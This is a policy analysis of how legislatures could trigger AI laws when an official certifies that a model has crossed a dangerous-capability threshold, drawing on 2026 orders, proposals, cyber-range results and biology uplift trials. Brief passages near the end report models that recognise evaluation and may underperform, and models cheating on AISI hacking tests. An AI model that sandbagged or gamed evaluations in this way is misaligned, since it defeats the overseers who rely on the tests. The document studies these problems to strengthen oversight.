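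Suppose that the first model able to help a novice make a pathogen appears on 1 January 2028. With the early certification, the export ban has already been in force for six months. With the late certification and no backstop, anyone may lawfully export the model for a year. The backstop cuts that to six months, which is still far too long because someone could copy the model's weights abroad in an afternoon.

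An earlier backstop would close more of the gap, but if the backstop starts the law, no cheap testing system exists yet, and small firms have to pay for the experts the trigger was meant to spare them. A legislature could spare small firms much of this expense by applying the backstop only to developers with large revenues and letting smaller ones wait for the cheap system, or by paying for the smaller firms' tests until that system exists. The first option leaves a gap if a small firm builds a dangerous model, so the second is safer when the possible harm is severe.

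Legislators should choose the backstop date mostly by asking when the law should start if it had no trigger. They should not pick a distant date on the assumption that an official will act sooner, because the law may end up starting on the backstop date, which in the EU became the only starting date.

A backstop date still depends on a guess about when the danger will arrive, and the danger could arrive sooner. A legislature that wants compliance to be cheap could reduce that risk by adding a second trigger. The law would then start when an approved testing system exists, when an official certifies that a model has become dangerous, or on the backstop date, whichever comes first. The official could start the export ban in January 2028, even if every available test was still expensive, provided that someone could recognise the danger and had the authority to certify it.

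## Who could certify that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

As of December 2026, no official in the United States or the European Union can bring an industry-wide AI law into effect by certifying that a model has become dangerous. The closest existing powers let officials designate individual models. The director of the US National Security Agency can label a model a "covered frontier model", and the European Commission can find that a model poses "systemic risk". A legislature that wanted a law to take effect on certification could borrow from either process, because the official's hardest task would still be working out what a model can do.

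### The NSA director's classified threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The threshold concerns only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

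Developers get no hearing, though the government shares its assessments with them "as appropriate". The order creates no rights enforceable in court. Designation has few formal consequences. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order rules out any licensing requirement, and Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute authorizing it.

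The key sentence is also ambiguous. The departments must "determine the threshold at which" a model should be designated, and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read literally, the director sets the threshold, and a later clause leaves the decision about whether a given model has passed it to "the Federal Government", without naming an official. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that no outsider with technical expertise could catch a mistake. A conditional law with this wording might also fail the test in *Consumers' Research*, because nobody outside the government can check an official who sets a secret threshold and then applies it.

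Most critics of the order have focused on the secrecy. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote that a company can decline to join the programme but cannot decline the label, which rests on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that an intelligence agency makes the decision, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hickok (2026) argues in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that smaller companies and academic researchers cannot learn where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments.

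Some of this has a good security reason. Hickok accepts that an adversary who had the benchmark could work out which exploits the US government can detect. A developer who had it could also train a model to score just below the threshold.

But the government can publish the threshold while keeping the test secret. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export-control rules have done this for decades, giving companies published figures, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy proposes that the government publish the kinds of ability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence, and a simple screen that developers can use before training ends to see whether to expect a review. The developer would then receive a written explanation, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to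 another government authority.

When one model's test result creates duties for every developer, at least the certificate and the threshold have to be public, because all developers need to know when the law takes effect and why. A secret designation can work, though imperfectly, because only one company has to know about it.

De Mooy also wants a model to be cleared for release if the government doesn't finish its review in time. That is fair to a developer who has cooperated, but the review period should start only once the testers have full access. Otherwise a developer could avoid a full review by handing over the model late.

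### How the scheme stood by late 2026

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It does leave out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026). That excludes advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

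On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump called this "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The accord therefore relies on auditors whom the companies choose and pay, rather than on an official's finding.

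The only real compulsion in 2026 came from a different power, the export controls that the Commerce Department put on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June. Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By 1 July the department had agreed to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The controls were in effect a 19-day emergency order, for which the government had published no criteria.

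Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group, at the government's request. It launched the model broadly after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The argument is persuasive because a company that has just seen a rival lose its main products has reason to cooperate even without a legal duty. The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but outsiders cannot tell without a published standard.

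*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a more hopeful view. It argues that the order creates something a mandatory system would need: a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress could use such a benchmark in a conditional law, but it would first have to remove the power of the official who applies the threshold to change it.

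### The European Commission's designation

The EU's AI Act has a public procedure with two routes. The first relies on Article 51's presumption about models above the compute threshold, so the Commission does not have to make a finding. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

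Under the second route, the Commission can designate a model that used less computing, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Article 90 lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification, and the panel must give its facts and reasons. The Commission is free to disagree with the panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, computing, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

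The Act's hearing procedure comes from product-safety law, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. A developer can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and must give new, detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission also publishes a list of the models in the category. Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

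The EU AI Act is a much better starting point for a conditional law than the American order. Anyone can read its criteria, and its presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model. But Annex XIII sets no passing score for benchmarks and no weight for each criterion, so two honest officials could disagree about the same model. That is tolerable when the result is a duty to test and report, but it would be a serious weakness in a law that stopped every developer from releasing certain models.

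The six-month wait for reassessment would need to be shorter too, because a developer could replace the model in that time. An activation can also bind companies that had no part in the original finding, and they should not have to wait that long to point out that a laboratory scored a test wrongly.

### The proposals of 2026

None of the proposals below is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says states may move faster than Congress.

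| Proposal | Kind | Who decides | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, shutdown power | Emergency order | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | The developer halts the model at once |
| California, cap on AI that designs AI | Could be an activation | The state | Left to a future bill | Limits on automated AI development |
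| Frontier Act | Emergency order | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The company suspends or limits development |
| Amodei, waiting period | Automatic rule, with an order to extend it | No named agency | A new model with greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days or more before it helps to build others |
| Amodei, capability limits | Order against one model | No named agency | Capabilities beyond set limits without better safeguards | The government can block training or use |
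| Fist, Khan and colleagues | Closest to an activation | Left to a future statute | Danger thresholds for automated AI research | Pressure on companies to avoid the riskiest research |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban | No certification needed to start it | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits | Nobody may build such a system |

California's proposals come from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the state's Government Operations Agency wrote with its emergency office and outside experts. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), officials issuing an order would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passes. The developer would get a court hearing after the order was issued. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*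 describes the power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. An order would therefore depend partly on the company's conduct, unlike a capability threshold, which depends only on what the model can do.

The same report separately recommends giving California the power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Using this power would be an activation if an official could switch on one cap for every developer. The bill would then need to define the event that triggers the cap, because an official who could impose it whenever it seemed wise would be choosing a policy rather than certifying an event. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according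 to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

In Congress, the Frontier Act clearly gives the decision to the commerce secretary, but the terms "catastrophic" and "imminent" both leave the secretary a good deal of judgement. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure and perhaps a congressional override. After *Chadha*, Congress would have to pass that override as an ordinary law.

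The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, and also systems with certain precursor traits, so that the ban applies before superintelligence exists. A developer would break such a law by building the system, even if no official had made a finding first. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular system had one of the traits. If a court decided this in a prosecution or lawsuit, its ruling might come after the system had done damage. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could presumably decide in advance. Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts share Casar's doubts about Amodei's plan and think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

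Anthropic's proposals have become more specific over the year. In June the company called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would run the tests. The government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company through a defined administrative process.

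Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a waiting period that would begin without anyone's certification and that a "qualified agency" could extend. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day waiting period on itself for any new model that advances the frontier, except when the model is doing safety research. The company can judge for itself whether a model advances the frontier, but a statute would have to give that decision to someone else or replace it with a numerical threshold.

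The power to extend a waiting period may matter more than the waiting period itself. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI speeds up AI research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because researchers kept working with the best model already in use, which was only slightly worse than the one held back. These figures depend on one forecasting group's assumptions about AI progress. If they are roughly right, an automatic wait would add little delay, and an agency would have to extend it repeatedly to add more. It would then matter a great deal which agency held that power and what it had to find before using it.

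Amodei's fifth principle comes closest to a capability threshold. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that it would let the government block the training or use of a model whose capabilities exceed certain limits when safeguards have not improved to match. An official would need to determine what the model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough for it. A laboratory can measure the model's capabilities against a fixed test, but whether the safeguards are good enough is partly a policy question, which the legislature should settle in the statute.

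The August 2026 recommendations by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are structured like a conditional law. But a statute based on them would still have to appoint someone to determine whether a model or company has exceeded a threshold. The evidence would come from how the company's own researchers work, so that person would need access to the company's internal operations as well as its models.

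### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics say that rules backed by an AI company amount to *regulatory capture*, in which an industry controls the body meant to regulate it. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules only the leading laboratories can afford to follow let those laboratories write the rules and keep competitors out. Le Pogam adds that Amodei says much about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who could switch it off.

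The second version is about the evaluators. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, claims that the AI safety organisations likely to do the testing have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. On this view, mandatory testing would give the company's friends power over its rivals.

Amodei has a fairly good answer to the first version. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, approvingly quotes his argument that federal law should set a minimum, leave states free to go further in most areas, and not shield companies that comply from lawsuits. A company serving its own interests would more likely ask for one national rule and immunity from lawsuits. Anthropic's June thresholds also exempt developers with small AI revenues and research budgets, so nearly every start-up would be exempt. The burden would be heaviest for a well-funded company just behind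 the leaders, because it would pay for the same tests out of a smaller income.

None of this answers the second version. Shared funders and friendships are not control, so Hot Air goes too far in saying that Anthropic and its associates directly control all of these institutions. But the worry about evaluators does not depend on Anthropic. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. CalMatters, which reported the remark, also describes two remedies in California's report. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of any who lost their independence, and it would consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

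Having the state assign auditors is the more useful of the two, because it addresses bias both for and against the developer. An auditor who depends on a developer for future work may be slow to report that its model is dangerous, while one with friends at a competitor may be too quick to do so. If neither the developer nor the auditor chooses the match, the first auditor has less to gain from leniency and the second cannot choose which developer to audit. The state would still have to exclude auditors with a financial interest in the developer or the competitor, and avoid favouritism itself.

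### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Access to models | Skill | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency (NSA) | Voluntary, up to 30 days | High on hacking, unproven elsewhere | Poor, as part of the Defense Department | Very low |
| Standards institute (NIST) | Voluntary agreements with some developers | Broad, with experience of testing models | Moderate, under the commerce secretary | High if the law protects publication |
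| State emergency office | Mostly second-hand, through reports and verifiers | Good on emergencies, limited on AI | Answers to the governor | Moderate |
| Licensed private verifier | Potentially the deepest | High, but varies by firm | Weak if developers choose and pay it | Full results to the regulator, less to the public |
| Expert panel | Usually relies on others' tests | High, across several subjects | High if members have no industry ties | High if it must publish reasons |

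The NSA is a strong candidate to test AI models for hacking ability because it is skilled at hacking itself, but it is a poor candidate to certify the result. It belongs to the Defense Department, which has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026, so even a correct finding against an Anthropic model would look like part of that dispute.

NIST has a more suitable mission and some experience, since its testing centre evaluates models before release. Earlier agreements also gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public results. The reported order to stop publishing assessments also shows how easily an administration can keep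 the centre's findings from the public. A conditional law that relied on NIST should therefore require it to publish its finding within a set number of days and forbid anyone to delay publication.

A state emergency office is better suited to stopping a model that is already causing harm than to certifying that one has crossed a capability threshold. Its staff know how to act fast and coordinate others, but those skills matter less when judging what a novice could do with a model. The office would have to rely on verifiers for that judgment, so its certificate would be only as reliable as their reports.

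Private verifiers could have the most direct access to the models, because Amodei's plan and Anthropic's own commitments would place evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees. So far the companies have not given evaluators all of that access, thezvi writes, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. An expert panel, by contrast, can be independent and cover biology as well as hacking. But its members do not normally run laboratories, so they are best placed to check whether someone else's tests support the conclusion that a model has crossed the threshold.

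The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already handle classified work. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money, which is an advantage over private verifiers. The extra step would take time and resources, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings. However, the Defense Department would designate the centres under this proposal, so they would share some of the NSA's difficulty with an Anthropic model.

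A law that covers several dangers should probably divide the work of certification among several bodies. A research centre or the NSA could run the secret parts of a hacking test, and NIST could run or commission the biology tests. NIST would then publish a single report, an expert panel would have a short fixed period to object in public, and a civilian department head would sign the certification. The department head should have to answer any objection in writing, but the panel should not have a veto, because a few members could then keep the law from taking effect.

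This arrangement would fail if testers needed a developer's permission to examine its model. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps when major developers decline to take part. A conditional law would give them more reason to decline. A developer that shares its model under Executive Order 14409 risks a label, but under a conditional law it might trigger costly duties for itself and all its competitors. A developer that suspected its model would pass the threshold would have the most reason to refuse. The duty to give testers access therefore has to apply from the day the law passes, even if every other duty begins only after certification.

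## Proving that a capability threshold has been crossed

Once testers have access to a model, the official has to name it and prove that it can do a stated thing when tested in a stated way. Another laboratory could repeat the finding that "GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and no human help, took over the test network in 12 of 12 runs", but nobody can check the claim that "GPT-6.2 Astra is dangerous".

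A model's name can be too vague, because developers may go on training a model after naming it. Each saved version is called a *checkpoint*. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before. A certificate based on the older checkpoint would have described a weaker model with the same name. The certificate should identify the exact version, for instance by a digital fingerprint of its weights.

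### Why training compute is a poor shortcut

A legislature can avoid most of the work of proving capability by basing its threshold only on the computing used to train a model, as California, New York and Illinois do with their threshold of 10^26 operations. But on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that to train. Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

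Suppose a conditional law takes effect when a model "trained with more than 10^26 operations" passes a test of dangerous ability. Most of the 2026 Claude models could pass that test without triggering the law. A compute threshold also covers models that pose little danger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and many of them will be well behind the best models by then. The research organisation Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would exclude even more models that, like Anthropic's, could pass the test.

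*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter, to pick out models that warrant a notification or an evaluation. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and add other measures. This works well for harmless models, because a developer whose model is caught needlessly only has to put it through an evaluation. But it doesn't solve the problem shown by Kaplan's figures, since evaluators never examine a model that falls below the filter. A legislature could lower the threshold, but it would do better to impose the duty to provide access on any developer that spends heavily on AI research, because a company that learns to train models with less computing will usually still have a large research budget.

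The compute figure is also harder to obtain than it looks. It is easy to read, but an official can get it only from the developer's own records. Anthropic contacted a writer to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, according to a note by Willison (2025). Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable estimates for recent models.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare a different number, *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and "transformative" abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared once the loss fell below 0.8. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which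 score.

Kaplan replied that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A law covering models with a loss below 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi adds that loss also varies with the data and with how a developer divides text into units, which makes it hard to compare companies. Regulators have good reason to collect loss figures as an early warning that a developer's models are improving quickly, but an official would still have to test a model to certify what it can do.

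### A hacking test that two models passed

The best direct evidence so far comes from a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that testers ask a model to attack. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional research company, with three separately administered sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. AISI built it with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted way in.

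Each model started on one machine with a network connection and no login details. Its goal was to recover the password hash, a scrambled but reusable form of the password, for an administrator account in the research section. AISI gave the models no hints. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

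After twelve successes in twelve runs, an official could say with 95 percent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions was at least 78 percent. A model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed in all twelve runs about once in twenty tries.

But the conditions limit what the official could certify:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- No human or AI defender was watching the network or responding to the attack.
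- One Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A fault in the router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

A law about what a model *can* do should probably ignore its safeguards, because anyone who steals the weights can try to remove those safeguards. The router fault is more serious. AISI acknowledges that the models in effect started inside a network that had already been broken into, and it will correct this in the next version.

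The result therefore supports a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can, without human help, take over a small hardened network from the inside when nobody is defending it. It doesn't prove that the model can break into a well-defended company from outside. Peter Haigh of the NCSC also warned that the result was not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise a share of British company networks on their own.

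OpenAI calls its own threshold for this kind of ability "Critical". It says a model reaches the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack "end-to-end" on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rates both Astra models as Critical. AISI thinks the way the models invented and tested their own methods supports the rating, according to Curs de Guvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

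The Zero Energy test supports a "Critical" rating but doesn't establish it. The test used one simulated network, so it proves little about "many" real ones. It comes closer to meeting the second definition, because the models received only a goal and devised new techniques, but an attack that starts inside the network isn't end-to-end. If "Critical" were a statutory threshold, a certification based on this test alone would be easy for a lawyer to challenge. OpenAI had other evidence, including its own evaluations.

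Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the choice of test. The security company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on a different set of challenges, using real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite. It would not have met a statutory threshold of one elite challenge, even though it never failed a completed run of Zero Energy. It also solved only 30 percent of the medium challenges, fewer than the hard ones, so a drafter can't assume that a higher difficulty label makes a stricter threshold.

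A legislature may also misjudge how soon models will pass a test. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most AI tests become too easy to be informative within years or even months. This matters less for a trigger, because a model that passes an old test still has the ability it measures. But if the legislature chooses a test it expects no model to pass for years, the law could take effect before anyone has prepared. A statute that named only "Zero Energy", without specifying a version, would also lead to disputes over whether a pass on the version with the router fault counted.

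### A laboratory trial without a clear answer

A finding about biology would be much harder for an official to reach. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 (77 people). For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks modelled on the process for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

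The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

An official could not certify from this study either that the models helped novices or that they made no difference. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the study had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely to get that far. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

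Karnofsky's proposed threshold is a 10 percent chance of success for a novice, and the observed rate in the trial was about half that. But if the true rate had been exactly 10 percent, about one in nine trials of this size would still have produced four or fewer successes. The official could say that the models had probably not reached 10 percent on these tasks, but not with 95 percent confidence. The trial also differed from the situation Karnofsky describes. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made success easier, but they had eight weeks instead of six months.

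*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a much clearer result from a different kind of test, in which novices worked on biology problems that could be solved on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds. The ratio of the accuracy rates is roughly 3.5. A statute that took effect at "four times" without saying which ratio it meant would invite a lawsuit, because this result meets the threshold only when measured by odds.

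A law that relied on the computer test might therefore have taken effect, while one that relied on the laboratory trial would not have. The trial is closer to the danger that legislators care about because it tests laboratory work rather than answers on a screen. But it was slow. Hong and colleagues finished it in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and by December 2025 developers had replaced the tested models with much stronger ones. They also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. An official could use the trial to design the next one, but not to certify anything about the models on sale today.

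### How many test cases an error rate needs

Some proposed triggers depend on a test's accuracy. The automatability trigger, for example, limits false positives and false negatives to 1 percent each. Showing that a test meets such a limit takes far more cases than most people would guess.

A test that wrongly clears 1 percent of dangerous models has a 0.99^n chance of catching *n* of them in a row. To be 95 percent confident that a test's true error rate is below 1 percent, the tester needs a run of correct answers long enough that this chance is below 5 percent. The shortest such run is 299, so the tester needs 299 dangerous models and no mistakes. A single mistake raises the number to 473. Showing to the same standard that the test rarely flags harmless models takes another 299 harmless models, again with no mistakes.

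Nobody has 299 dangerous models to test. Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028 goes up to only 306, and most of those should be harmless. A laboratory could make hundreds of variants of one dangerous model, but the test would tend to make the same mistake on all of them, so they would not count as 299 separate cases. A legislature that wants a provable standard could accept an error rate of up to 3 percent, which requires 99 cases without a mistake, or define in the statute what counts as a substitute.

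Even a test that meets the 1 percent limit will wrongly flag some models, though these errors make up a smaller share of all flags when dangerous models are more common. If a law covers 5 of 100 models, a test with error rates of 1 percent will on average catch 4.95 of them and wrongly flag 0.95 of the other 95, so about 16 percent of its flags will be wrong. If the true error rates were 3 percent, that share would rise to 37 percent.

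A single false positive is enough to activate the law for everyone, whereas a mistaken designation affects only one company, which can ask for another test. If laboratories tested 100 models and none was dangerous, a test with a 1 percent error rate would still have a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one. The remedy is to require a second test to confirm the result before the official can certify it. If the second test had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent of those in the first, the chance of a false activation would fall to about 1 percent, and the two tests together would still catch 98 percent of dangerous models. The second laboratory should use different tasks, since rerunning the same ones could repeat the same mistake.

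### A failed test proves less than a pass

A model that completes a task has shown that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have brought it out. Researchers call bringing out a model's abilities *elicitation*, which includes finding good instructions, giving the model suitable tools and letting it work for long enough.

A test's computing budget can by itself change whether a model is found to have crossed a threshold. AISI found that standard tests limit how much computing a model may use on a task, and that raising the limit changes the measured ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. A limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its successful runs before they finished. A statute that names a test should therefore set a minimum computing budget and let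 the laboratory raise it as computing gets cheaper.

Testers also tend to know some models better than others. AISI said its tests might slightly understate what open models can do because it had not tuned the tests for them, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Trials with human users can also understate what a model can do if the users don't take full advantage of it. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, although a photograph of a struggling cell culture might have given it very useful information.

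A newer difficulty is that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects this to happen more often. A model could perform below its real ability, and an official who sees signs of this should treat a low score as inconclusive. A high score is still good evidence of ability, since a model can't perform above its real ability.

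A model can cheat on a capability test, for example by finding the answer in a badly hidden file, and so appear to have a skill that it did not use. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Someone therefore has to read the record of each successful run before the official relies on the result, and the laboratory should explain in its report how the model succeeded.

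The main lesson for drafters is that the law should depend on proof that a model *can* do something, never on proof that no model can. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies partly justify releasing their models by showing an upper limit on the risk, and that this gets harder as models pass the available tests. Congress required proof of a negative in its 2003 law on importing medicines, which then did not take effect for almost 17 years.

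### Evidence that the developer wants to keep private

Much of the best evidence belongs to the company whose model the official is judging. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an evaluation non-profit, study its internal data for about 11 weeks and interview its staff. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also compared Anthropic's published August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

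An official who had read only the redacted public report would have underestimated the speed of progress. Redaction matters most when the threshold is based on AI that automates AI research, because nearly all the evidence is inside the company. The statute has to give the official access to the unredacted report.

Evidence that a threshold has been crossed may be too sensitive to publish in full. Anthropic removed enough from METR's report to limit what METR could say about its estimates. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a good one even for people who don't care about Anthropic's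 profits, because a certificate meant to reduce a danger shouldn't help competitors create it.

But McCandlish's reasons apply to how a model became capable, and the official has to certify only that the model is capable. The certificate can state the model's version, the ability tested, the passing score, the budget and the result without revealing anything about the training data or methods. The official and the expert panel would see the rest in confidence. The statute should list what a developer may ask to have removed and let the official decide each request, because a company that chooses its own redactions can remove anything embarrassing.

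METR could not publish its detailed estimates, but it could still say that the public report was an understatement. This suggests a further rule that a reviewer who has seen the confidential evidence may always publish a conclusion, including whether the redactions would mislead a reader.

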